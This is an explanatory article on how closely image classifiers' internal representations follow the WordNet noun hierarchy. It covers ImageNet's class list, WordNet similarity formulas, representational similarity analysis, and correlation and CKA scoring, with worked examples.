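# Whether image classifiers' internal representations follow the WordNet hierarchy, and how the agreement is measured

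## WordNet, ImageNet and what agreement would mean

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list. Since about 2010, researchers have trained and compared classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose labels are nouns from WordNet, a database of English words. WordNet arranges its nouns in a hierarchy, in which a corgi is a kind of dog, a dog is a kind of mammal and a mammal is a kind of animal. A standard classifier is trained without this hierarchy, using only photographs and class numbers, and the numbers don't indicate that classes 162 and 263 are both dogs. Researchers have nonetheless found that classes close together in WordNet tend to have similar internal representations, meaning similar patterns of numbers inside the trained network. It is less settled how closely these representations match the hierarchy and how much of the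 match comes from the way people measure it.

### WordNet's nouns

Psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began work on WordNet in 1985. *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993) describes it as a dictionary based on psycholinguistic principles, meaning experimental findings about how people store words in memory. Its unit is the synset, a set of synonyms that stand for one concept. The word "board" belongs to several synsets, including {board, plank} for the piece of timber and {board, committee} for the group of people.

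The hierarchy is built from one relation between synsets, hyponymy. A concept x is a hyponym of y, and y is a hypernym of x, if native speakers accept the sentence "an x is a kind of y". Maple is a hyponym of tree, and tree is a hyponym of plant, so maple is a hyponym of plant. A hyponym inherits all the features of its hypernym and adds at least one of its own, such as the hardness of maple wood. *WordNet* (Miller, 1995) also lists other relations, such as part to whole (a brim is part of a hat), but the hierarchy doesn't use them.

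Since at least version 3.0, every noun synset in WordNet has sat under a single top concept, "entity" (WordNet manual page *uniqbeg*, 2006). Any two nouns therefore share at least one ancestor, and the most specific one is their least common ancestor. For two breeds of dog, this is "dog" or something more specific, while for a dog and a truck it is near the top of the hierarchy. Several formulas use this ancestor to calculate a distance between two nouns. A synset usually has one hypernym but can have more, so the full WordNet is a graph and not a tree. *Hypernym Bias* (Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin, 2025) uses a version cut down to a tree for some experiments and the full graph for others.

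In WordNet, "whale" is a hyponym of "mammal" because the sentence "a whale is a kind of mammal" sounds right, even though a whale looks like a shark. Since hyponymy doesn't depend on appearance, a network that has learned only from pictures won't necessarily follow WordNet's hierarchy, and whether it does is an empirical question.

### The thousand classes

Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) set out to fill most of WordNet's 80,000 noun synsets with 500 to 1,000 pictures each. By August 2014 ImageNet held 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 synsets, as Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Most research uses a smaller set made for an annual competition. It has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training pictures (between 732 and 1,300 per class) and 50,000 validation pictures (50 per class) for checking a trained network.

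The organisers picked the 1,000 synsets so that none is an ancestor of another. A class may still have finer concepts below it in WordNet, but the competition does not use them as labels. The concepts above the classes, such as dog, mammal and vehicle, are not classes either, so no picture is labelled simply "dog".

The list has a somewhat haphazard history. For the first competition, in 2010, the organisers drew synsets at random and removed obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they changed 321, dropping, for example, "New Zealand beach", which has no clear outline in a picture. In 2012 they replaced 90 synsets with dog breeds to test fine distinctions, and the list has stayed the same since.

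Malashin and colleagues count 522 classes of artifacts, 398 of animals and 80 others. Huang, Zhen and Liu (2021), in *Semantic Relatedness Emerges in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Designed for Object Recognition*, count 517 artifacts and 407 living things, a wider category than animals. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) divides the 398 animals into 269 wild ones, 127 domestic breeds and two extinct creatures, the trilobite and the triceratops. Only groom, baseball player and scuba diver fall in WordNet's person branch, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021).

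*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) sorts all 1,000 classes by hand into eleven groups, with WordNet as a guide. The five animal groups again add up to 398 classes.

| Group | Classes |
|---|---|
| Devices | 172 |
| Dogs | 130 |
| Tools, containers and assorted objects | 117 |
| Clothing and coverings | 92 |
| Buildings, other structures and furnishings | 90 |
| Mammals other than dogs | 88 |
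| Vehicles | 68 |
| Plants, fungi and food | 63 |
| Invertebrates | 61 |
| Fish, amphibians and reptiles | 60 |
| Birds | 59 |

Sources differ on how many classes are dogs. The organisers give 120 breeds. *L-WISE* (2024), a study of how people learn visual categories, leaves out some classes that might confuse participants and uses a block of 118 consecutive classes. The 130 in the table presumably includes wolves, foxes and other wild relatives. On any of these counts, roughly one class in eight is a dog.

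This imbalance matters because most comparisons with WordNet work on pairs of classes. A thousand classes make 499,500 pairs. About 42% of them (522 × 398 = 207,756) join an animal to an artifact, so a score over all pairs depends a good deal on how animals are separated from artifacts. Pairs of dog breeds are only 1.4% of all pairs, but 9% of the pairs where both classes are animals.

### Training on flat labels

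For each picture, a classifier outputs 1,000 probabilities, one per class, which sum to 1. The label is a list of the same length, with a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other. Training consists of adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so as to lower a penalty called the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which multiplies each entry of the label by the logarithm of the matching probability, adds up the results and flips the sign. Since all but one of the entries are 0, a single term survives:

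loss = −log(probability of the true class)

Given a picture of a Pembroke corgi, one network might assign a probability of 0.6 to Pembroke and 0.4 to beagle, while another assigns 0.6 to Pembroke and 0.4 to pickup truck. Both incur a loss of −ln 0.6, about 0.51. The loss pushes down the score of each wrong class in proportion to the probability it received, so it pushes down the beagle score in the first network exactly as hard as the truck score in the second. Shuffling the class numbers before training would not change how the loss works.

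Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, complain that this setup treats all wrong classes as "equally wrong". In 2010 and 2011 the competition's organisers also computed a hierarchical error measure, which penalised a wrong guess less if it was close to the correct class in WordNet. The 2012 rules kept only the flat measure, which scored each guess 0 if it matched the label and 1 if it did not (ImageNet, 2012). The organisers dropped the hierarchical measure because both measures had ranked the entries in the same order.

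Ordinary training labels don't encode the hierarchy, so it has to be added. Bertinetto and colleagues add it with "soft labels", which spread the label's weight over all the classes instead of putting a single 1 on the true class. A class at distance d from the true one gets a share proportional to exp(−βd), where d is the height of their least common ancestor divided by the height of the whole tree, and β sets how fast the share falls off. A very large β gives the ordinary label again, while a moderate β makes the loss smaller for mistaking a corgi for a beagle than for mistaking it for a truck. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) points out that methods of this kind tend to make milder mistakes but more of them. Networks trained this way give little evidence about whether a hierarchy appears without such training.

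The loss used to train a standard classifier does not explicitly reward a hierarchy, but WordNet still influenced training. It supplied the class list, and a network that must tell 120 dog breeds apart has to learn a great deal about dogs. WordNet also had some effect on which pictures ImageNet's organisers found. They searched the web for each synset's synonyms, and when a synset's definition contained a word from its parent, they also searched with that word added. For "whippet", they added searches for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound".

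### Class means and class templates

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using its weights and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a given picture are its activations. AlexNet, which won the 2012 competition, has eight layers, and the last one produces the scores for the 1,000 classes.

To compare classes rather than single pictures, researchers need one list of numbers per class. One option is the class mean, the average of a layer's activations over many pictures of the class. Huang and colleagues computed class means for AlexNet from the 50 validation pictures of each class, then correlated every mean with every other. Averaging removes variation in things like pose and lighting. It also hides how widely the pictures of a class scatter, so the distance between two means doesn't show how much the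 classes overlap.

The other option is the class template, which requires no pictures. A class's template is its list of weights in the final layer. To score the class, the network multiplies each weight by the matching activation from the previous layer and adds up the products, usually with a constant. Two classes with similar templates will therefore both score high on the same pictures. *Semantic Depth Matters* (Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski, 2025) compares templates by the angle between them. Class means and templates can lead to different conclusions about the same network. Means can be taken at any layer and vary with the choice of pictures, whereas templates exist only in the final layer and stay fixed once training stops.

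### Three claims

"The network reflects WordNet" can mean at least three things, and it helps to keep them apart:

- The network separates animals from artifacts.
- Its classes form nested groups at several levels, with dogs inside mammals and mammals inside animals.
- Its graded distances match WordNet's throughout, so that whenever WordNet puts one pair of classes closer together than another pair, the network does too.

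The evidence is strongest for the split between animals and artifacts. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) examined which classes several public classifiers confuse, and found that more than 98% of the errors stayed within one of two groups, natural objects or artifacts. This agreement is modest because it covers only one division, which a network might learn from visual cues such as fur and foliage without having anything like a taxonomy.

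A stronger form of agreement is for the groups to be nested. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) maps ImageNet pictures using a similarity measure obtained by slightly perturbing a network's weights. The map separates animals from objects, and the animal area has separate regions for dogs, primates, birds and insects. But such a map could look right even if many of the distances between and within the regions were wrong.

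The claim that distances match throughout is by far the most demanding, since it covers all 499,500 pairs of classes, including whether a toaster is nearer to a kettle than to a lamp. It also has the weakest support. A single correlation over all the pairs does not establish it, because a network that only separated animals from artifacts would still score well above zero. Huang and colleagues therefore sort most of the classes into 19 broad categories, such as fish, mammal, device and furnishing, and measure the correspondence with WordNet separately between and within these categories.

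### Why interpretability researchers care

Interpretability methods, which study what goes on inside trained networks, are hard to test because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Adam and colleagues first tested their method on a small network trained on addition and division modulo 97, where they could check that it distinguished the two tasks. The right answer is less certain for a network trained on photographs, and the next best thing is WordNet, which they call a "natural (though only partial) source of ground truth". If a new method finds two terriers no more closely related than a terrier and a teapot, there is reason to doubt the method. But because WordNet is only a partial guide, a mismatch may also arise because the network groups things differently or because WordNet doesn't reflect what looks alike.

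Some researchers use WordNet to label training data. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) takes 55 broad concepts, such as plant, tool and vehicle, and labels each ImageNet picture with the ones that are hypernyms of its class. We would expect a model trained on those labels to agree with WordNet.

The question also interests cognitive scientists. Huang and colleagues wanted to know whether people need conceptual instruction to form a hierarchy of objects, or whether seeing many objects is enough. They studied a network because, unlike a child, it can be exposed to objects without any conceptual instruction.

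Filus and colleagues argue that a network's mistakes, more than its correct answers, make its decisions intuitive to people. If similar templates go with frequent confusions, an engineer could predict a network's likely errors from its weights before testing it on any pictures. Errors also differ in severity. Bertinetto and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, for which mistaking a lamppost for a tree matters much less than mistaking a person for a tree. They measure the severity of a mistake by the height of the least common ancestor of the true and predicted classes. Comparing well-known ImageNet classifiers from several years, they found that the number of mistakes had dropped sharply, but the remaining mistakes were about as severe as before.

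## Turning WordNet into distances between classes

WordNet records which concepts are more general than others, but not how far apart two concepts are. To compare it with a network, researchers need a number for every pair of classes, and most get it from one of six formulas that computational linguists devised for work on text. Three count links in the hierarchy, and the other three also use how often words occur in a body of text.

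Few researchers program the formulas themselves. *WordNet::Similarity*, by Pedersen, Patwardhan and Michelizzi, describes a free Perl package that computes all six, and NLTK, a Python toolkit, does the same. In the table, x and y are the two classes, A is their least common ancestor, and IC is information content, explained below. The scores for dog and cat come from NLTK's *Sample usage for wordnet*. They are on different scales, so they can't be compared across rows.

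| Measure | Formula | Dog and cat |
|---|---|---|
| Path | 1 / (links on the shortest path + 1) | 0.2 |
| Leacock-Chodorow | −ln[(links on the shortest path + 1) / (2 × greatest depth in the hierarchy)] | 2.028 |
| Wu-Palmer | 2 × depth(A) / (depth(x) + depth(y)) | 0.857 |
| Resnik | IC(A) | 7.911 |
| Lin | 2 × IC(A) / (IC(x) + IC(y)) | 0.886 |
| Jiang-Conrath | 1 / (IC(x) + IC(y) − 2 × IC(A)) | 0.449 |

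### Measures that count links

Dog and cat are each two links below "carnivore", their closest shared ancestor in WordNet. The path between them has four links, which gives a path similarity of 1/5. This measure assumes that every link covers the same distance in meaning, but WordNet's links clearly don't. Budanitsky and Hirst, in *Evaluating WordNet-based Measures of Lexical Semantic Relatedness*, contrast the tiny step from "rabbit ears" to "television antenna" with the large one from "white elephant" to "possession".

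Leacock-Chodorow similarity takes the negative logarithm of the same path length, scaled by the maximum depth of the taxonomy. That depth is constant for all nouns, so the measure ranks pairs exactly as path similarity does, and a study that compares only rankings needs just one of the two.

Wu-Palmer similarity takes depth into account, assuming that neighbours deep in the hierarchy are more alike than neighbours near the top. Two classes directly under an ancestor at depth 3 score 6/8 = 0.75, while two directly under an ancestor at depth 17 score 34/36 = 0.94. Path similarity is 1/3 in both cases. The usual convention counts the top concept as depth 1, so the score can never be zero, according to the Perl package's page on MetaCPAN.

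### Measures that count words

The other three formulas use information content instead of the count of links. The information content of a concept c is −log p(c), where p(c) is the probability that a noun drawn from a body of text refers to c or anything below it. Each occurrence of "nickel" counts towards nickel, coin and every concept above them. Rare, specific concepts therefore have high information content, and the top concept, which covers every noun, has zero.

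Resnik similarity is the information content of two concepts' least common ancestor, so it does not depend on how much each concept differs from that ancestor. Lin similarity and Jiang-Conrath distance account for these differences. Lin similarity is twice the ancestor's information content divided by the sum of the two concepts' information content. Jiang-Conrath distance is that sum minus twice the ancestor's information content. NLTK uses the reciprocal of this distance as a similarity.

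Wu-Palmer is the special case of Lin in which each step down the hierarchy multiplies a concept's probability by the same factor, q. A concept n links below the top then has probability qⁿ and information content −n log q, which is proportional to its depth. The factor −log q cancels from Lin's formula, leaving Wu-Palmer's, with the top concept at depth 0.

Scores of this kind depend on the text used to count words. NLTK gives dog and cat a Jiang-Conrath similarity of 0.449 with counts from the Brown Corpus, a million words of American English, and 0.285 with counts from the Book of Genesis. Counts from ordinary text also mix up senses, since each occurrence of "nickel" adds to the counts for both the coin and the metal. It also isn't obvious why a word's frequency in print should be relevant to how similar two things look.

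### Which studies chose which

Image research has no standard choice of measure. Filus and colleagues use the three link-counting measures. *Evaluation of Output Embeddings for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (Akata, Reed and colleagues, 2014) uses path, Lin and Jiang-Conrath to describe classes for which a system had no training pictures. *Supplementary material for Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning* (Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues) uses Lin to sort 5,146 other ImageNet concepts by their closeness to the thousand classes, and defines the probabilities over the part of WordNet that ImageNet covers. Bertinetto and colleagues use the height of the least common ancestor, which is not one of the six measures.

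The choice of measure may have little effect on an overall score. Garcia-Gasulla, Ayguadé and colleagues (2016), in *A Visual Embedding for the Unsupervised Extraction of Abstract Semantics*, tried all six measures, using two different bodies of text for each of the three that require one. Across these nine settings, the average rank correlation with a network's similarities ranged only from 0.44 to 0.49. However, the measures can rank particular pairs of classes differently.

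### A retriever, a truck and a reef

Filus and colleagues print the chains of ancestors for three ImageNet classes, counting "entity" as depth 1. Golden retriever is at depth 18, garbage truck at 12 and coral reef at 8. All three chains begin with entity, physical entity and object. The retriever and the truck then share one more concept, "whole", at depth 4, while the reef goes off under "geological formation". Judged by the least common ancestor, the retriever and the truck are therefore the closer pair. Wu-Palmer gives the opposite result:

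- retriever and truck: 2 × 4 / (18 + 12) = 8/30 = 0.27
- truck and reef: 2 × 3 / (12 + 8) = 6/20 = 0.30

WordNet's uneven depth causes the reversal. WordNet follows biological classification for animals, with levels such as chordate, vertebrate and placental, and has far fewer levels for landforms. The extra levels enlarge the denominator for the retriever even though they are irrelevant to comparing it with a truck.

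The retriever also has a shorter chain than the one printed, because "dog" has two parents in WordNet, "canine" and "domestic animal". NLTK lists both routes from dog to the top, with 14 concepts on the route through "canine" and nine on the route through "domestic animal". Dog is seven links below animal by the first route and two by the second. Golden retriever is four links below dog, so its depth is either 18 or 13. With 13, its Wu-Palmer score with the truck rises to 8/25 = 0.32, and the retriever and the truck are again the closer pair.

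| Measure | Retriever and truck, through "canine" | Retriever and truck, through "domestic animal" | Truck and reef |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 0.043 | 0.056 | 0.067 |
| Leacock-Chodorow | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Wu-Palmer | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

Using the shorter route corrects the order only for Wu-Palmer similarity. Path similarity and Leacock-Chodorow still place the truck nearer to the reef than to the retriever, because 14 links separate it from the reef and at least 17 separate it from the retriever. This error can't occur with Resnik similarity. Every whole is an object, so "whole" has at least as much information content as "object", regardless of their depths.

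Programs differ in which route they use. *Source code for nltk.corpus.reader.wordnet*, by Bethard, Bird and colleagues, keeps a longest and a shortest depth for every concept. For Wu-Palmer, it counts links along the shortest path from each class up to the shared ancestor, so it returns 0.32 for the retriever and the truck. Putting the printed depths into the formula gives 0.27, although the two methods would always agree in a tree.

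### Several parents, and cutting the graph down to a tree

Few nouns in WordNet have more than one parent, but many have more than one route to the top because an ancestor has several parents. *The Geometry of Meaning* (Anabalón, Garcés and colleagues, 2025) counts 82,115 nouns, of which 2,213, or 2.7%, have several parents and 21,524, about 26%, have several routes. Most of the latter have exactly two routes, but one noun has twelve, which place it at depths from 8 to 13. Dog breeds, which make up roughly one ImageNet class in eight, all inherit the two routes of "dog". "Wheeled vehicle" sits under both "container" and "vehicle", and the route through "vehicle" would put the garbage truck at depth 13 instead of 12.

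When classes have several parents in WordNet, two classes can have more than one candidate for their least common ancestor. Pedersen and colleagues provide three rules for choosing one, which take the candidate with the highest information content, the one at the greatest depth, or the one on the shortest path. NLTK changed its rule between versions 2 and 3, after the old one had given strange results for some pairs, such as chef and fireman. According to its documentation, its Wu-Palmer scores for nouns still don't always match those of the Perl package. Two studies can therefore use slightly different Wu-Palmer similarities for the same classes.

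Some researchers avoid the problem by deleting links until every concept has one parent. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, keep the parent that puts a concept deepest and break ties alphabetically. For dog, this rule keeps "canine" and drops "domestic animal". Each pair of classes then has exactly one path and one least common ancestor. But with the retriever fixed at depth 18 and the truck at 13, the Wu-Palmer scores are 8/31 = 0.26 for retriever and truck and 6/21 = 0.29 for truck and reef, so the reversed order returns. Dropping "domestic animal" also removes any closeness dogs had to other domestic animals through that parent.

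Broad trends seem to persist when the WordNet graph is reduced to a tree. Nava and Wyart found that how often two words occur near each other in Wikipedia falls roughly exponentially with the distance between them, both in the full graph and in their tree. This result concerns averages over thousands of word pairs, so it is weak evidence that the tree preserves the distance between any single pair of classes.

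### Ties

The formulas produce far fewer distinct values than there are pairs of classes. NLTK's score of 2.028 for dog and cat implies that the noun hierarchy has a maximum depth of 19, so no path between two nouns has more than 38 links. The 499,500 pairs of ImageNet classes must therefore share fewer than 40 values of path similarity, an average of more than 12,000 pairs per value. Budanitsky and Hirst noticed that Leacock-Chodorow scores for word pairs also took only a small number of fixed values.

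Resnik similarity has a different kind of tie, because it gives the same score to all pairs with the same least common ancestor. For any animal and any artifact in ImageNet, that ancestor is "whole", so about 42% of all pairs share a single value. Wu-Palmer gives these pairs different scores, but only according to the depths of the two classes, so a higher score means that WordNet has fewer levels above the animal or the artifact, not that the two are more alike.

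WordNet can place thousands of pairs of classes at the same distance, but a network's similarities rarely tie. No network could therefore reproduce WordNet's ranking perfectly, and the order in which it ranks the tied pairs is neither right nor wrong.

### Wrong word senses

All six formulas compare synsets, not words, so each label must first be matched to the right synset. ImageNet's classes come with WordNet identifiers, so this step is already done. CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small pictures in 100 classes, has only plain words as labels. When Filus and colleagues looked these up, the default sense of "plate" was home plate, the base in baseball, but the pictures showed dishes. They corrected this and similar cases by hand.

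Such an error changes all 99 of a class's distances, and the change can be large. For "bus" and "car", Pedersen and colleagues give a Lin score of 0.62 if the car is an automobile, 0.53 if it is a railway car and 0.21 if it is a cable car. A common shortcut is to take the highest score over all the senses of both words. That works if the words are used in related senses, but it can also pair senses that no picture in the collection shows.

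For each synset, Nava and Wyart choose the word that most often has that meaning, according to WordNet's usage counts, and drop synsets for which no word is a clear choice. This left them with 11,735 synset-word pairs from a starting list of 17,566 words.

### How well the measures match human judgement

Budanitsky and Hirst compared five measures with two older sets of ratings, in which volunteers had scored pairs of words from 0 to 4 for similarity of meaning. One set has 65 pairs, rated by 51 people. The other has 30 of the same pairs, rated by 38 people. The correlations for the four of these measures defined above were:

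| Measure | 30 pairs | 65 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang-Conrath | 0.850 | 0.781 |
| Lin | 0.829 | 0.819 |
| Leacock-Chodorow | 0.816 | 0.838 |
| Resnik | 0.774 | 0.779 |

These figures are high. When ten new volunteers rated the 30 pairs, their individual ratings had a mean correlation of 0.885 with the original averages, which is a reasonable ceiling for any formula. None of the differences between the measures was statistically significant. Budanitsky and Hirst left out Wu-Palmer because it is a special case of Lin, so they did not test how well it matches these ratings. In a separate test, they used the measures to find misplaced words in newspaper articles, and Jiang-Conrath did best.

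The ratings are weaker support for work on images than the correlations suggest. Many of the pairs are either near-synonyms, such as "car" and "automobile", or plainly unrelated, such as "noon" and "string", and a formula can score well by separating these two extremes. ImageNet has few synonyms among its classes, and most of the interesting comparisons fall between the extremes, where the measures can fail badly. People rated the similarity of "furnace" and "stove" 3.11 out of 4, and that of "fruit" and "furnace" 0.05. Yet Lin, Leacock-Chodorow and Jiang-Conrath all made fruit and furnace the closer pair, and Resnik gave the two pairs the same score. Budanitsky and Hirst call the amount of data inadequate, and add that the volunteers rated words when the real interest is in particular senses.

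Human judgements of similarity also seem to follow WordNet only below a certain level. Filus and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Wang and Hirst, who found that the depth of two concepts' least common ancestor was unrelated to how similar people judged them when that ancestor was shallower than depth 5. Below that level, people judged pairs with a deeper common ancestor to be more alike. "Object" and "whole" are at depths 3 and 4, so people may well have no firm view on whether a garbage truck is more like a golden retriever or a coral reef.

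## Comparing a network's similarities with WordNet's

Each WordNet formula turns the thousand ImageNet classes into a similarity matrix, a table with one value for every pair of classes. To compare a network with WordNet, researchers build a second matrix from the network and measure how well the two match. This method is called representational similarity analysis (RSA). *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) introduced it in neuroscience for comparing brain recordings with computer models, where it is hard to tell which unit of the model corresponds to which recorded channel. RSA avoids that problem because the two matrices have the same rows and columns, even if the systems have nothing else in common. Researchers can therefore use it with WordNet, which has an entry for each class but no units to match with the network's.

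The procedure has five steps: choose a layer, get one list of numbers (a vector) per class, compute the similarity of every pair of vectors, score how closely these similarities match WordNet's matrix, and test the score against chance. Researchers make different choices at each step, so two published figures for agreement with WordNet may not measure the same thing.

### Choosing a layer

Huang and colleagues recorded AlexNet's responses in its five convolutional layers, which scan the picture for local patterns, and in its last layer. In the last layer, the class mean for "beagle" is the average score that beagle pictures get for each class. In the layer before it, the class mean is the average of the features from which the network computes those scores. Both layers are reasonable choices, but the last layer is closer to the network's behaviour, while the one before it is closer to its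 internal representation.

Convolutional layers measure each feature at many positions in the image. AlexNet's fifth layer has 256 features, each measured at 13 × 13 positions, or 43,264 numbers in all. If a researcher keeps all of them, a bird on the left of a picture and the same bird on the right give different vectors. In *Semantic Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks by Taxonomy Extraction*, Horta, Sobczyk and colleagues average each feature over its positions, which removes this difference along with any information about layout.

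### Class means, class templates and confusion matrices

Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, warn that measurement noise biases the usual distances. A network always gives the same response to the same picture, so here the noise comes from the choice of pictures used to compute each class mean. If two classes have variances v₁ and v₂ and each mean uses m pictures, the squared Euclidean distance between the means is too large by (v₁ + v₂)/m on average. The excess is small when m is large, but it is larger for classes whose pictures vary a lot, so those classes look more isolated than they are.

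Class templates can be compared without any pictures, which is much faster than running a test set after every round of training. *Beyond Accuracy* (Filus and Żarski, 2025) therefore uses them to follow a network as it trains. But templates cover only the final layer, and they show how the network separates classes, which is not quite the same as how similarly it represents their pictures. The corgi and beagle templates have to differ in whatever features separate the two breeds, even if the dogs look very similar.

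The angles between templates are also partly arbitrary. Adding the same vector to all 1,000 templates changes these angles but not the network's probabilities, because every class's score changes by the same amount. Subtracting the average template from each one before measuring the angles removes this ambiguity. The effect is probably small in practice, because minimizing the training loss does not shift the average template.

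Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) provide some evidence in *How Far Is Too Far?* that templates and pictures give different similarities. They averaged the template matrices of ten ImageNet classifiers and compared the result with a matrix based on pictures, built with DINOv2, a network trained without labels. For each picture, they found the most similar pictures in every other class. The rank correlation between the two matrices was only 0.43. Part of the gap could come from comparing different networks, so they also trained a final layer on DINOv2 to get its templates. These agreed even less with the ten classifiers' templates, with a correlation of 0.24. Templates from two other networks trained without labels had correlations of 0.25 and 0.56.

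The third source is the confusion matrix, which records how often the network labels pictures of one class as another. The RSA page of MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, lists confusion frequencies among the behavioural measures that can be used to build a matrix. Filus and Żarski divide each row by its total, so an entry might be the share of beagle pictures that the network labels as corgis. The result may not be symmetric, because a network may mistake beagles for corgis more often than corgis for beagles.

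Confusions reflect what the network does, but an accurate network makes too few of them to compare most pairs of classes. The AlexNet that Huang and colleagues trained classified 51% of the 50,000 validation pictures correctly. Its 24,500 errors could fill at most 2.5% of the 999,000 cells for wrong answers. At 90% accuracy there would be 5,000 errors, and at least 99.5% of the cells would be empty. An empty cell could mean that the network nearly confuses two classes or that it would never confuse them. A confusion matrix is therefore informative about close relatives but contains almost no information about whether a truck is nearer to a teapot or to a jay.

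### Cosine, correlation and Euclidean distance

When each class has one vector, there are three common ways to compare two classes. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it ignores the vectors' lengths. Correlation is the cosine after subtracting each vector's average from its entries. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the vectors, which depends on both direction and length.

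Correlation, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can disagree about which vectors are closest. For example, (2, 4, 6) is twice as long as (1, 2, 3), and (3, 4, 5) adds 2 to each of its entries. Both have a correlation of 1 with (1, 2, 3). Cosine similarity puts (2, 4, 6) closer (1 versus 0.98), while Euclidean distance puts (3, 4, 5) closer (3.46 versus 3.74). If all vectors are first scaled to length 1, squared Euclidean distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so cosine similarity and Euclidean distance rank every pair the same way.

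The best similarity measure depends on whether a vector's length carries meaning. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue that scale matters. Networks that start from different random weights develop similar directions of greatest variation, and Euclidean distances depend mainly on those directions. This helps if the directions reflect object type, but a strong direction that reflects something else, such as brightness, would also dominate the distances. Huang and colleagues' correlations between AlexNet's class means range from 0.99 (toy poodle and miniature poodle) to −0.62 (snail and fur coat).

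Cosine and correlation also depend on what all classes have in common. In many layers activations can't be negative, so the class means share a large component that pushes all their cosines towards 1. Subtracting the average over all classes from each class mean removes this component, and can change cosines and correlations considerably. It doesn't change Euclidean distances, because the average cancels out when one class mean is subtracted from another.

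### Eight classes on a tree

A small invented example makes the scores easier to compare. Suppose there are eight classes in four groups: corgi and beagle are dogs, robin and jay are birds, truck and bus are vehicles, and teapot and coffeepot are pots. Dogs and birds are animals, vehicles and pots are artifacts, and animals and artifacts meet at the top. Each class is three links from the top, and the 28 pairs of classes fall at three distances:

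- Four pairs, such as corgi and beagle, are 2 links apart.
- Eight pairs, such as corgi and robin, are 4 links apart.
- Sixteen pairs, such as corgi and truck, are 6 links apart.

Suppose a network gives the similarities below. The entry for a group with itself is the similarity between its two classes, and every other entry applies to all four pairs with one class from each group.

| | Dogs | Birds | Vehicles | Pots |
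|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Birds | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Vehicles | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Pots | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

This network's representations separate the four groups and place dogs near birds. They don't form an artifact group, though, because vehicles are closer to dogs than to pots.

### Pearson and Spearman correlation

The most common score is a correlation over the entries off the diagonal, counting each pair once. The diagonal compares each class with itself, which gives a perfect match in both matrices and would only inflate the score. If a is the tree distance of a pair and b its similarity in the network, with averages ā and b̄, the Pearson correlation is

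r = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(b − b̄)²]

In the example, the average similarity is 0.8 at distance 2, 0.3 at distance 4 and 0.1 at distance 6. The numerator is −9.37 and the two sums in the denominator are 59.43 and 2.01, so r = −9.37/√(59.43 × 2.01) = −0.86. The sign is negative only because one matrix holds distances and the other holds similarities, so reversing it gives an agreement of 0.86.

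Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, so it depends on the formula used for WordNet similarity. Path similarity, which is 1/(links + 1), turns the distances 2, 4 and 6 into 0.33, 0.20 and 0.14. With these values the correlation rises to 0.89, even though the tree and the network are the same.

Spearman correlation replaces the values with their ranks, giving tied values their average rank, and then applies Pearson's formula. It is the same for path length and path similarity because both put the pairs in the same order. In the example it is only 0.68. The tree places all 16 animal-artifact pairs at the same distance, while the network's similarities for them range from 0 to 0.2. This range is narrow, so variation within it has little effect on Pearson's r, but it contains 20 of the 28 pairs and therefore covers most of the ranks.

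Tied distances in the tree also limit the Spearman score. A network that ordered the three distances perfectly but gave all 28 pairs different similarities would score only 0.89.

The choices made before computing the correlation can matter as much as the type of correlation. Horta and colleagues connected a network's neurons according to how their activations correlate, then used each of two standard methods to turn the resulting graph into one vector per class. For ResNet-152, the Spearman correlation between the classes' similarities and WordNet's path similarity was 0.43 with one method and 0.54 with the other.

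### Centred kernel alignment and uncentred cosine

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is another way to compare two similarity matrices, K and L. Kornblith and colleagues proposed it for comparing two networks, or two layers, that have seen the same pictures. It starts by centring each matrix, which means subtracting from every entry the average of its row and the average of its column, then adding back the average of the whole matrix. In matrix notation this is HKH, where H = I − (1/n)**11**ᵀ, n is the number of classes, I is the identity matrix and **1** is a column of ones. The score is then

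CKA(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / √[tr(KHKH) × tr(LHLH)]

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes this as the cosine of the angle between the two centred matrices. When the similarities are inner products of activations, the score runs from 0 to 1.

CKA differs from a Pearson correlation in two ways. It subtracts a separate average for each class, so the score is unaffected if one class is rather similar to all the others, and it includes the diagonal. To apply CKA to a tree, one can count the links that two classes share on the path from the top. The count is 3 for a class with itself and 2, 1 or 0 for the three kinds of pair. CKA requires an inner product, which this count is. If each class has a list with a 1 for every link above it and a 0 for every other link, the count is the inner product of the two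 classes' lists. With this measure, the example network scores 0.96. Much of that comes from the diagonal, which is an eighth of the entries here but would be only a thousandth with 1,000 classes.

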